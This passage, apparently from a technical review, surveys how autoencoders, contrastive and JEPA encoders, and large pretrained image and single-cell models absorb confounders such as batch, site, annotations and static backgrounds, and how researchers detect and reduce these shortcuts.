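where z is any feature uncorrelated with the confounder and r is the correlation between the confounder and the outcome. In the numerical example, r is 0.62 and the limit is 0.78, which S reaches exactly. With r = 0.3 the limit is still 0.95. A weak link between confounder and outcome therefore costs very little, and the small internal losses of AD-AE would fit datasets that differed only moderately in grade.

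The external gain may have a second cause. The fifth dataset had its own laboratory signature, absent from the training datasets. Such a signature can move latents into a region where the downstream model had no training examples, and the model can predict poorly there even if dataset and outcome were unrelated in training. The experiment doesn't distinguish this effect from reliance on a shortcut.

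### Transfers across sex and age

Dincer and colleagues also tested AD-AE on 672 samples of glioma, a type of brain tumour. The downstream model predicted whether a patient had glioblastoma, a particularly aggressive form, or a lower-grade glioma. Sex was the confounder, so they trained the model on women and tested it on men, then did the reverse. AD-AE did best in both directions. It also transferred well after they balanced the mix of tumour types, which differed between the sexes.

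The age experiment split patients into those within one standard deviation of the mean age and those further from it, a group that combined the youngest and the oldest. AD-AE again beat the ordinary autoencoder whichever group the downstream model was trained on, and the gain was especially large when that was the middle group. The other correction methods need categories, so they could not be used here.

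These transfers were easier than the breast cancer test because the encoders had trained on all the patients, and AD-AE had used everyone's sex or age. Only the downstream model had not been trained on the test group. The results therefore apply more to someone who already has unlabelled samples from the people the model will be used on than to a hospital that receives a finished encoder.

### When drug mechanism and imaging week overlap

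Glastonbury, Nellåker and colleagues (2018), in *Adjusting for Confounding in Unsupervised Latent Representations of Images*, found a similar mixture in microscope images of breast cancer cells. The cells had received various drugs at various doses, and the laboratory had imaged them over ten weeks. Glastonbury and colleagues trained a convolutional autoencoder on small patches centred on cell nuclei. When they mapped the latents of 92 drug treatments in two dimensions, the treatments within several clusters shared both a mechanism of action (how a drug affects the cell) and an imaging week.

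They then classified each treatment by its three nearest neighbours among the latents, before and after adversarial training to remove information about the imaging week. The penalty weight sets how strongly this training penalises latents from which the week can be predicted.

| Penalty weight | Correct mechanism | Correct week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary autoencoder) | 84.8% | 64.1% |
| 1 | 59.8% | 42.4% |
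| 50 | 55.4% | 35.9% |
| Chance | 15.2% | 31.5% |

At the highest weight, the latents contained almost no information about the week, but still predicted the mechanism correctly more than three times as often as chance. Glastonbury and colleagues took the drop from 84.8% to 55.4% as an estimate of how much the imaging week had helped. Some of the drop could also come from real biological information that the adversarial training destroyed. When certain mechanisms appear mainly in certain weeks, a feature that reflects the mechanism also predicts the week, so the encoder is penalized for storing it. A test on images from a new week could have helped distinguish these explanations, as the fifth dataset did for AD-AE, but the study did not include one. The sample is also small, and the final score for the week is only four treatments above chance.

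In a second collection, of tissue slides from about 800 people, the confounder was ischaemic time, a continuous variable measuring how long a tissue spends without a blood supply. Several latent entries correlated with it. The p-value was around 10⁻¹⁵⁰, but the correlation was only 0.18, equivalent to about 3% of the variance.

### Simulated images with a controlled correlation

In real data, nobody knows all the factors behind an image or how strongly they are related. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) therefore used simulated and laboratory images whose generating factors, such as an object's size and the viewing angle, are known exactly. They made two factors correlate in the training images, varied the strength of the correlation, and trained 4,260 models. Most of these were from six kinds of VAE designed for disentanglement,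 which means giving each factor its own latent entry.

In this setting, the signal and the confounder are correlated, as they become when people choose which cows and camels to photograph. They were independent in the causal graph used so far.

When size and angle were strongly correlated, the models typically used two entries that each mixed both factors. One entry tracked size and angle changing together along the main line of the correlation, and the other stored departures from that line. Principal components would mix the factors in the same way. If two factors have variance 1, equal influence on the pixels and a correlation of 0.9, their sum and difference (each divided by √2) have variances of 1.9 and 0.1. A linear VAE with a variance threshold between these values would keep the sum and lose the difference. Träuble and colleagues illustrate the risk with foot length and body height,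 which a model may merge into a single entry for size.

They measured the mixing by scoring how hard it was to separate each pair of factors in the latent space. Higher scores mean more mixing, and the numbers in brackets are medians for the uncorrelated pairs.

| Correlated pair | Strong | Medium | Weak | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
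| Orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
| Two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

The effect grew with the correlation in every image set, but it was large only in the first. The usual disentanglement measures, which cover all factors together, did not reveal it. Träuble and colleagues also proved that a model cannot avoid some mixing if it assumes independent latent entries and fits correlated data perfectly.

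An autoencoder's latent can mix two factors without losing either. One model trained on strongly correlated sizes and angles did well at reconstructing combinations that had essentially no chance of appearing in its training data. Its latent had kept both factors in a form that a further calculation could separate.

Träuble and colleagues did that calculation with only 100 images labelled with size and angle. They found the two mixed entries, fitted a linear regression from them to the true factors, and replaced the entries with its predictions. The mixing score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 under the strong correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 under the medium one. With 10,000 labels, the score under the strong correlation was only slightly lower, at 0.15.

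The linear repair failed when the correlation involved more than two entries, or when a factor such as colour had no natural order. A nonlinear model helped in these cases. The first limitation would be serious for the breast cancer autoencoder, where most of the entries correlated with the dataset. Träuble and colleagues also trained models on pairs of images that differed in only one factor. These models often separated the factors perfectly, but such pairs are hard to obtain when the images show people, because nobody can photograph the same patient with only their age or sex changed.

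### Larger encoders for cells and brain scans

Much larger encoders still have this problem. In *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025) tested Geneformer and scGPT, two encoders of gene activity in single cells. Geneformer was trained on 27 million cells and the largest version of scGPT on 33 million. Both learn to predict hidden genes from visible ones, much like a masked autoencoder. On pancreas cells from five sources, Geneformer's latents grouped mainly by batch and retained little visible information about cell type. scGPT's latents separated cell types somewhat better, but batch was still their main structure.

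Batch effects were clearest in Geneformer. On every dataset, batch explained a larger share of the variance in its latents than in the original data. Masking probably offers little protection, because a sequencing technique affects many genes at once. Poor training may also contribute. When scGPT couldn't use its summary of the whole cell, its predictions of gene activity were less accurate than always predicting the average.

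Later work is more favourable to Geneformer. *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* reports that the model's latents were robust to differences in preprocessing software and in how laboratories preserved the cells, but still sensitive to whether the laboratory had sequenced whole cells or only nuclei. Further training with cell-type labels largely corrected this, even though the labels came only from whole cells. In *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis*, specialised correction methods still removed batch effects better than the large encoders did without such training.

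In *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026) examined BrainLM, a masked autoencoder for recordings of brain activity, on scans collected for research on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A linear probe on its latents identified which of nine sites a scan came from with 94.3% accuracy, but predicted the ADHD diagnosis with only 66.7% accuracy. Conventional measures of how brain regions vary together, corrected for site, reached only about 64% on diagnosis, so the scans themselves may contain little information about it.

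Tao and colleagues also applied ComBat to BrainLM's latents. Afterwards, the linear probe identified the site only 28.5% of the time, but a nonlinear classifier still identified it 64.0% of the time. Testing with a linear probe alone would have made the correction look much more complete than it was.

Experiments with SwiFT, a brain-scan encoder trained by a contrastive method instead of reconstruction, show how confounding by site can inflate diagnostic accuracy. Classifiers trained on its latents diagnosed ADHD with 76.9% accuracy at one site and 72.0% at another. When all the patients came from one site and all the healthy people from the other, accuracy rose to 100%. Classifiers also told the two sites apart with 100% accuracy using only healthy people, so they could have reached 100% on the diagnosis from site differences alone.

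The collection's Peking site had scanned people in three batches with identical scanners and settings, but the third batch was still the most distinct in BrainLM's latents. Tao and colleagues could see this only because someone had recorded the batches, and the other experiments also looked only for confounders that researchers could name in advance. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) points out that researchers can almost never measure every source of batch variation in large microscopy screens. Dincer and colleagues had not yet tried removing several confounders at once, so even a latent that revealed nothing about the dataset could have contained other differences between laboratories, such as variation among batches within a dataset.

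## What contrastive and other joint-embedding encoders keep and discard

A joint-embedding encoder isn't trained to reconstruct the image, so explaining many pixels doesn't by itself make a feature useful. A faint mark can be more useful than a large shadow if the mark helps the encoder match two views of the same image.

Random alterations called augmentations, such as cropping and colour changes, create the two views. Matching the views favours features that survive these alterations, and the need for variety favours features that differ between images. The encoder keeps features that do both and discards whatever the augmentations scramble. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) gives colour as an example. Two crops of a photograph usually have similar colours, so an encoder can match them by colour alone and learn little about the objects. SimCLR prevents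 this by changing the colours at random.

A hospital's trace in an X-ray meets both conditions. It differs between hospitals, and Zech and colleagues found it in most regions of the image, so two crops of an image will usually share it. Unless an augmentation scrambles the trace, storing it is an easy way for the encoder to help match the views.

### How much augmentation removes irrelevant noise

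In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) calculated how strong the augmentations must be for linear encoders. In their model, each input is a signal plus irrelevant Gaussian noise, and the two occupy separate directions. The augmentations add further noise. Some of it has the same distribution as the irrelevant noise, scaled by a factor α, so a larger α means the augmentations target the irrelevant noise more strongly. The rest can fall in any direction, including the signal's.

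The reconstruction encoder receives an augmented input, and its decoder has to rebuild the original. The joint-embedding encoder, a matrix W, minimises

E‖Wτ₁(x) − Wτ₂(x)‖²  subject to  E[Wτ(x)(Wτ(x))ᵀ] = I

where τ₁ and τ₂ are two random augmentations and I is the identity matrix. With centred data, the constraint gives every latent entry a variance of 1 and makes the entries uncorrelated.

Van Assel and colleagues solved both problems exactly. When signal and nuisance lie in directions at right angles, each solution amounts to ranking the directions by a score and keeping the highest. For a direction with variance v in the data, to which the augmentations add variance a, the scores are:

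Reconstruction: v²/(v + a)

Joint embedding: v/(v + a)

The joint-embedding score of a direction is the share of its variance that comes from the image rather than the augmentations. High variance alone does not raise this score, because the constraint rescales every latent entry to the same variance. The reconstruction score multiplies that share by v, so it favors high-variance directions.

In the numerical example, the signal S has variance 1 and the nuisance 3C has variance 9. Suppose the latent has one entry and the augmentations add noise of variance a to the nuisance but leave S unchanged. Reconstruction then drops the nuisance only if 81/(9 + a) is less than 1, so a must exceed 72, eight times the nuisance's own variance. Joint embedding drops it if 9/(9 + a) is less than 1, which is true for any positive a.

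Ordinary augmentations disturb the signal too, which makes both thresholds higher. Let v_S and v_C be the variances of signal and nuisance, and let a_S be the augmentation noise on the signal. With one direction for each, no other noise on the nuisance and unlimited data, the thresholds of Van Assel and colleagues become:

Reconstruction: α² > v_C(v_S + a_S)/v_S² − 1

Joint embedding: α² > a_S/v_S

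If the augmentations add noise of variance 1 to S, the thresholds rise from 8 to 17 for reconstruction and from 0 to 1 for joint embedding. The table shows what a one-number latent keeps in several cases.

| Noise variance added to S | Noise variance added to 3C | Reconstruction keeps | Joint embedding keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | C | No preference |
| 0 | 1 | C | S |
| 0 | 80 | S | S |
| 1 | 0 | C | C |
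| 1 | 1 | C | C |
| 1 | 10 | C | S |

Joint embedding does better only when the augmentations disturb the nuisance proportionally more than the signal. In the fourth row they disturb only the signal, and both encoders keep the confounder. This corresponds to a hospital trace that survives cropping and colour changes while the crops cut away parts of the lung.

Reconstruction has the advantage when the nuisance is weaker than the signal. If the second coordinate were C/2, a reconstruction encoder would drop it without any augmentation, while a joint-embedding encoder would still need augmentation to do so. Van Assel and colleagues therefore recommend reconstruction when irrelevant features are weak and nobody knows which augmentations to use, and joint embedding when irrelevant features are strong or good augmentations are available.

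These thresholds assume that the latent has exactly as many entries as the signal has directions. If the latent in the example had two entries, the joint-embedding encoder would keep both S and C regardless of the augmentations, because the constraint requires two uncorrelated entries and only S and C are available to fill them.

### Corrupted photographs

To test whether deep networks behave similarly, Van Assel and colleagues corrupted photographs from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They compared a masked autoencoder (MAE) with two joint-embedding methods, DINO and BYOL, which avoid giving all images the same latent through the design of the network rather than by comparing different images. The table gives linear-probe accuracy, in per cent, at the mildest and most severe levels of corruption.

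| Encoder | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 64.9 to 46.8 | 61.6 to 44.8 | 64.1 to 51.3 | 25.1% |
| DINO | 68.7 to 60.2 | 67.6 to 59.0 | 69.4 to 64.9 | 10.5% |
| BYOL | 66.7 to 58.7 | 67.2 to 56.4 | 70.1 to 63.8 | 12.4% |

MAE lost about twice as much accuracy as the others under every corruption except Gaussian noise, where BYOL's drop was closer to MAE's. This agrees with the theory for strong nuisances, but the three methods differ in more than their objectives, and BYOL also used a different type of network. The corruptions were also unrelated to the class of the photograph, so they offered no shortcut, and the test measured robustness to corruption.

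### When the nuisance also affects the outcome

The theory has the same gap, because Van Assel and colleagues draw the irrelevant noise independently of the labels. One of their main conclusions depends on this independence. They prove that, with enough examples, a linear model trained directly on labels learns to ignore the noise under any augmentation. Each label appears with many different noise values, so the average product of noise and label tends to zero, and so does the weight on the noise.

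With a confounder, that average does not tend to zero. In the numerical example, Y = S + 0.8C in training, and the average of Y times 3C is 2.4. Without augmentation, linear regression gives the second coordinate a weight of 2.4/9, or about 0.27. More data make the estimate of this weight more precise but do not prevent the error that appears when C stops affecting Y.

The results about encoders carry over because the encoders never use the outcome. If the augmentations scramble the confounder C enough and the latent has only one entry, a joint-embedding encoder keeps the signal S, and no downstream model can rely on C. But this requires choosing augmentations that disturb C more than S, which is difficult if nobody has identified the confounder.

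Van Assel and colleagues mention batch effects in single-cell data as a typical irrelevant feature. But if one laboratory supplied most of the diseased cells, collecting more labelled cells in the same way would not stop a supervised model from using the batch to predict disease.

### Feature suppression

The constraint in the linear theory forces the encoder to fill every latent entry with something new. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR ask for less. For each view, they require the encoder to pick out the other view of the same image from a set of other images, called negatives. The usual loss, InfoNCE, is

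−log [exp(s⁺/T) / (exp(s⁺/T) + Σ exp(sᵢ⁻/T))]

where s⁺ is the similarity between the latents of the two matching views, sᵢ⁻ is the similarity to the i-th negative, and T is a setting called the temperature. Once a single feature makes the match much more similar than all the negatives, learning another feature hardly reduces the loss. An encoder may then use the easy feature and ignore the rest, which researchers call feature suppression.

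Chen and colleagues demonstrated it with pictures of two handwritten digits. One digit always measured 20 by 20 pixels, while the other ranged from that size up to 80 by 80. They trained one encoder with SimCLR and another with labels, then tested linear probes on each digit separately. The SimCLR results here are for a temperature of 0.2.

| Size of the other digit | Small digit, SimCLR | Other digit, SimCLR | Small digit, trained with labels |
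|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| 40 × 40 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| 50 × 50 | 87.5% | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| 60 × 60 | 24.9% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| 80 × 80 | 20.3% | 99.4% | 99.0% |

SimCLR almost stopped encoding the small digit when the other digit became large, even though the small digit never changed. An untrained network scored 16.5% on it. Lowering the temperature to 0.05 helped, but accuracy on the small digit still fell to 39.9% in the last case. With eight digits of equal size in one picture, SimCLR's latents still gave about 99% accuracy, so the number of objects was not the problem.

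In a harsher test, Chen and colleagues added channels to each image that contained a random number, the same at every pixel and in both views. On CIFAR-10, a number of fewer than 15 bits was enough to make the encoder ignore the photograph completely. A 15-bit number has 32,768 possible values, so in a batch of 1,024 images, about 97% have a number that no other image shares. The encoder can therefore match nearly every pair by the number alone. Larger batches help little, because the batch must double to offset each additional bit. Chen and colleagues estimate that 30 bits would require more than a billion images per batch.

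When they repeated the test on handwritten digits with a variational autoencoder, the extra channels had little effect, because the decoder still had to reconstruct the digit and the random number did not help it do so. An autoencoder with enough capacity can retain features that a contrastive encoder suppresses, even though reconstruction favours high-variance features.

A confounder with only a few values is less dangerous in this respect. Knowing which of two hospitals an X-ray came from provides at most one bit, but picking one image out of 1,024 takes ten. Encoding the hospital therefore helps, but at least nine bits must still come from elsewhere in the image. A trace that also differs from patient to patient, such as a printed patient number visible in both views, could suppress other features much more.

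### Why lower loss does not prevent suppression

*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proved that longer or better training need not stop an encoder from suppressing features. The proof considers inputs made of several independent features, each spread evenly over a sphere, and latents that also lie on a sphere. With unlimited negatives, InfoNCE is lowest when matching views have identical latents and the latents as a whole are evenly spread. An encoder can achieve both by copying a single feature. For any feature, there is therefore one encoder that distinguishes its values and another that suppresses it, and both reach the lowest possible loss. The theorem does not establish which of these encoders training will find.

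Experiments by Robinson and colleagues suggest that contrastive training often finds an encoder that represents the easier feature. They trained 33 encoders on pictures of objects with ten possible colours, ten shapes and ten textures, and seven more on photographs with handwritten digits pasted over them. Encoders with lower loss tended to represent colour and digits better, but shape, texture and the objects in the photographs worse. Choosing an encoder by its training loss would therefore have tended to give worse features for recognising shapes, textures and photographed objects.

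Making the matching task harder, by lowering the temperature or choosing negatives that resemble the image, improved the encoder's representation of shape and texture but worsened its representation of colour. A second theorem explains this trade-off. If the two views and all the negatives share certain features, every encoder that minimises the limiting loss suppresses those features. Negatives that resemble the image in colour therefore push the encoder away from colour and towards other features.

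To avoid the trade-off, Robinson and colleagues developed implicit feature modification, which alters the latents during training. It moves the matching latent away from the image's latent and the negatives towards it, which weakens the features the encoder currently uses. The encoder trains on the altered and original latents together. The team reports less feature suppression and better results on photographs and medical images.

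Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, found that how severely features are suppressed also depends on the contrastive method. They combined a CIFAR-10 photograph and a handwritten digit as separate channels of one image. Probes on SimCLR's latents recognised 99% of the digits but only 10% of the photographs, which is chance. With MoCo-v2, another contrastive method, probes recognised 98% of the digits and 77% of the photographs. To reduce suppression, the researchers train several encoders in turn. After each stage, they group the images by their latents and draw the next stage's negatives from the same group, so that the features already learned no longer help tell them apart. They then join the latents from all stages, which preserves what earlier encoders learned, including any confounder.

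Another option is to add a reconstruction task. *Reducing Predictive Feature Suppression in Resource-Constrained Contrastive Image-Caption Retrieval* (2022) studies encoders that match photographs to captions. If only one caption in a batch mentions a kitten, the encoders can find the right photograph from the kitten alone and ignore the rest of the scene. Requiring the caption's latent to predict the output of a separate sentence encoder improved retrieval, but only when the task was a constraint that kept the reconstruction error below a set level. Adding it as an ordinary second loss did not help, and neither did reconstructing the caption's words.

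### Recent work on suppression

Whether a feature counts as suppressed depends on the definition. Robinson and colleagues call a feature suppressed only if the distribution of latents is the same for every value of the feature, so the latent contains no information about it. In *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) count a feature as suppressed if a linear model cannot recover it exactly from the latent. A feature suppressed by this second definition can still be available to a nonlinear model, as the scanning site was in Tao and colleagues' corrected brain-scan latents.

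Wu and colleagues replace InfoNCE with a score that compares variation between images with variation between two views of the same image, in every direction of the latent space. They trained an encoder on images of white blood cells, then adapted it to distinguish acute promyelocytic leukaemia from other forms of acute myeloid leukaemia. It outperformed the self-supervised methods they compared it with, though the final test had only 24 patients. The score is unlikely to exclude confounders, because a stain or scanner trace scores very well if it differs between images but is identical in both views of each image.

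Most of these methods change the loss or the choice of negatives, not the data. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a study of audio encoders, instead examines which distinctions the training data require an encoder to make. That focus on data fits the digit experiments, in which Chen and colleagues controlled which digit the encoder learned by changing only the images.

### Why latent prediction can favour slow distractors

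In video, the two views can be consecutive frames. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) encodes the current frame and trains a predictor to forecast the latent of the next one. Because the encoder also produces the target, it can make the task easier by encoding features that are easy to predict, and the easiest are those that do not change between frames.

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, showed that fixed background noise can defeat the usual safeguards. They used VICReg, a loss that adds two penalties to the prediction error, one for latent entries that vary too little between videos and one for entries that duplicate each other. Suppose each video has its own background of random noise, which stays the same in every frame, and the encoder copies some of that noise. The next latent is identical to the current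 one, so the prediction error is zero. Both penalties are also zero, because the noise varies between videos and its pixels are unrelated. The total loss is then as low as it can be, although the latent contains nothing about what happens in the video.

In the numerical example, the strength of the trace matters little. C stays fixed within each video, while S has a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive frames. For a latent entry with variance 1, the best linear prediction has an error of 0.19 if the entry stores S and zero if it stores C. These errors are the same if the input contains C/10 instead of 3C, because the encoder can scale it up. With C/10, however, a reconstruction encoder with one entry would keep S.

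Sobal and colleagues tested the argument on a million short sequences of a dot moving in a square. The predictor received the dot's movements. When the background noise changed in every frame, the JEPA encoders ignored it and a linear probe could locate the dot. When the noise stayed fixed within each sequence, the encoders failed, even though the researchers had tuned the settings separately for each noise level. Reconstruction worked with both kinds of noise, even when the noise was up to one and a half times as bright as the dot.

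They also used sequences with three dots in separate colour channels. One dot moved as instructed, one moved unpredictably and one stood still. The numbers are the probe's typical error in locating each dot in a square with sides of length 1.

| Training | Instructed dot | Unpredictable dot | Still dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
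| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Predicting the movement from two frames | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

Both JEPA encoders captured the still dot's position far more accurately than the instructed dot's, although the predictor was given the instructed dot's exact movement. Reconstruction captured both positions. This is the opposite of the ImageNet-100 result, and the linear theory suggests why. The augmentations of the photographs disturbed some of the irrelevant detail. Here the views differed only in time, so the signal (the instructed dot) changed between them while the distractor (the still dot) stayed the same.

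The distractors in these tests are noise, since they don't affect any outcome. But a confounder can behave the same way. For example, a scanner's settings may stay constant throughout an ultrasound recording while the heart moves. If sicker patients are more often scanned on one machine, a latent dominated by those settings would give a downstream model little information besides the confounder.

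### What later studies add about slow features

The zero-loss argument shows that an encoder can reach zero loss by storing only the background, but not that training favors this over other zero-loss solutions. *H-JEPA* (2026) makes this criticism and gives a more general argument that the objective does favor background features, without assuming Gaussian noise or a predictor that just copies its input. Its argument cannot distinguish a static background from a distractor that moves predictably, such as a clock or a fan.

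Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, traced the failure in contrastive methods to the choice of negatives. Negatives normally come from other videos, so a background unique to each video identifies the right match. They reproduced the failure with the moving dot and with real recordings of a swinging pendulum. Without noise, the pendulum's positions formed a ring in a two-dimensional latent space that followed its angle. With fixed noise, the ring broke into separate clusters for different videos, and using longer videos did not prevent this.

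They then took the negatives from other moments of the same video. All the frames compared now had the same background, so encoding the background no longer reduced the loss, as the second theorem of Robinson and colleagues would predict. The ring reappeared, and at every noise level the probe errors stayed close to those of an encoder trained with labels.

The method works only if each video covers a wide range of the system's motion, and it can push apart the embeddings of identical positions when a movement repeats. It also performed poorly when the noise took about as long to change as the video lasted, although longer videos reduced this error. Gulati and Nemenman tested only contrastive losses, so the result may not extend to VICReg, which uses no negatives.

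Slowness may also be too simple an account of what JEPA encoders keep. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that training selects whole sets of features. Among the sets that fit in the latent, an ideally trained encoder keeps the one whose current values carry the most information about its own next values. Formally, it maximises the mutual information I(Fₜ; Fₜ₊₁), where Fₜ contains the set's feature values at time t. A traffic light that changes at random is hard to predict, but it helps predict whether a waiting cyclist will move. The encoder may therefore keep the light if it also keeps the cyclist.

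When features evolve independently, this reduces to the earlier rule that the encoder keeps the more predictable features. That rule explains the fixed-background result of Sobal and colleagues, and a 2026 finding by Karmann and colleagues that a model of the video game Pong encoded the slowly changing score but suppressed the ball. In experiments on simple image sequences, Levy and colleagues found that an unpredictable feature became easier to recover from the latent as it became more useful for predicting others. Strengthening the links within one set of features could also weaken the encoding of a competing set that had not changed. How well a signal is encoded can therefore depend on how predictable the rest of the recording is, including any confounder.

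Current systems for planning from video still have trouble with irrelevant backgrounds. *Flow-JEPA* (2026) reports that the planning success of LeWM, a recent JEPA model, fell from 86% to 67% after the researchers added noise to task-irrelevant parts of the background. They attribute the drop to the predictor's sensitivity to small changes in the latent, so it does not show that the noise displaced the signal. *MotionJEPA* (2026) tests for displacement more directly by adding static distractors to control tasks. It also notes that a common remedy, training encoders to infer the action between two frames, has the drawback of requiring a record of the actions. The three-dot experiment shows another drawback, since the encoder trained this way lost the still dot, which might be the wanted signal in other tasks.

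## Where shortcuts in large pretrained image encoders come from

Two research groups have looked for shortcuts in widely used image encoders, and they disagree about the cause. In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), Kauffmann and colleagues mainly blame the training method. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, in *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), blame correlations in the training data. Developers would need a new objective or new augmentations to fix a faulty training method, but might only need to select different images if the data is at fault.

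### Splitting a similarity into pairs of image regions

Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to find out why an encoder gives two images similar latents. BiLRP, introduced in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* by Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), measures similarity as the dot product of the two latents and divides it among pairs of regions, one from each image.

For a linear encoder the division is simple. If the encoder is a matrix W with columns wᵢ, the similarity of x and x′ is

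⟨Wx, Wx′⟩ = Σᵢⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ xᵢ x′ⱼ

Each term involves one entry of x and one entry of x′. In the numerical example, an encoder that copies its input (S, 3C) gives two items a similarity of S₁S₂ + 9C₁C₂. If the items have signals 1 and −1 and both have a confounder value of 1, the signal contributes −1 to their similarity and the confounder contributes 9. The total is 8, so the encoder treats the items as alike purely because of the confounder.

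Deep networks need an approximation. BiLRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Lapuschkin and colleagues had used to find the source tags on the horse pictures. LRP starts from the value of one latent entry and works backwards. At each layer, a unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to how much each contributed, until the shares reach the pixels. BiLRP does this for every latent entry m in both images, then combines the results:

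Rᵢⱼ = Σₘ Rᵢₘ(x) Rⱼₘ(x′)

Here Rᵢₘ(x) is the contribution of pixel i to latent entry m. Eberle and colleagues proved that these contributions add up to the similarity in ReLU networks without constant terms. They also tested BiLRP on a network that counts matches between two sequences of six digits, where the correct explanation is known. BiLRP's explanations came closer to the true matches than those of three simpler methods.

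The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) points out that the method in effect replaces every step of the network with a linear approximation. A strong link between two regions is therefore a good hypothesis about what the encoder responds to, which researchers can check by altering the images.

### Text on X-rays

Kauffmann and colleagues first examined PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. They imitated the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few scans of infected patients existed. All 342 positive X-rays came from a mixed-source collection on GitHub, which also supplied 193 negatives. Another 2,597 negatives came from the NIH, whose images predate the pandemic.

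A linear classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's latents reached a class-balanced accuracy of 88.6%, the average of its accuracies on positive and negative cases. It classified every NIH image correctly. Its accuracy was 75.2% on the GitHub images, where it misclassified 40% of the COVID-negative cases as positive. The test set contained only 25 such cases, so the 40% is a rough estimate.

The overall score is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that labeled every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative would have scored 82.1% on the same test set without using any medical information.

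BiLRP attributed the similarity between pairs of COVID-positive scans to text-like annotations on both images. Kauffmann and colleagues applied LRP to the classifier and found that it used annotations in the upper right corner as evidence against COVID-19. NIH images made up 94% of the negative training cases, and the COVID-negative GitHub images had different annotations, which helps explain why the classifier so often misclassified them. According to a statement from the researchers' institute, BIFOLD (*How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*), PubMedCLIP inherited its response to text from CLIP.

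This experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The encoder made the annotations easy for the classifier to use, but they predicted the diagnosis only because of how the researchers had assembled the classifier's training data.

### Logos on trucks and people with fish

The tests on everyday photographs allow a better comparison because Kauffmann and colleagues used four encoders with the same ResNet-50 design. CLIP was trained on images and text from the internet, SimCLR and Barlow Twins on ImageNet photographs without labels, and a baseline on ImageNet photographs with labels.

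One task was to distinguish eight kinds of truck. BiLRP showed that CLIP's latents for two garbage trucks were similar partly because both pictures had a text logo in the corner. The researchers then added such a logo to every test image. The other task was to distinguish 16 kinds of fish, some of which are usually photographed in an angler's hands. The researchers selected the photographs that contained people and reweighted the classes so that a person's presence no longer predicted the species. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

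| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with added logo | All fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

In the truck test, only CLIP lost much accuracy, and 55.1% of its errors on the altered images were trucks classified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders.

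The fish result is harder to interpret. Kauffmann and colleagues emphasise the fall in score from all fish images to those with people, but every encoder also scored lower on fish without people than on the full set. An average cannot exceed both of the scores it combines, so some of the fall must come from the reweighting. Comparing the last two columns avoids most of this problem, and only Barlow Twins did worse in that comparison when people were present.

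The errors suggest that SimCLR used the same shortcut. When SimCLR and Barlow Twins misclassified photographs with people, each guessed one of the six species that people most often hold more than 70% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the label-trained encoder.

SimCLR, Barlow Twins and the label-trained encoder were trained on the same photographs, so the difference between them seems to come from the training method, and probably from its use of cropping. CLIP differs from the others in both its objective and its training data, so its tendency to rely on text in images could come from either.

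### A fault detector that depended on image noise

Kauffmann and colleagues found their clearest case of a faulty method in industrial inspection. A detector called D2Neighbors sees only defect-free products in training. It scores a new image x by its distance to the training images uⱼ,

score(x) = softminⱼ ‖x − uⱼ‖²

where softmin is a smoothed version of the minimum. A high score means a likely defect. The detector did well on five kinds of product, with an average F1 score of 0.92. (F1 combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

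The squared distance adds up differences over all pixels, so slight grain across the whole image can count as much as a scratch. When the researchers split each score up by spatial frequency, the real defects appeared mostly in the middle frequencies. The highest frequencies contributed fine texture, such as wood grain and toothbrush bristles.

They then switched to software that smooths the photographs slightly as it shrinks them. The new images were cleaner, but the F1 score fell to 0.80 and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. Smoothing had removed the fine texture that contributed to every anomaly score, so more of the defective products scored below the alarm threshold. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more advanced detector that uses features from a pretrained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

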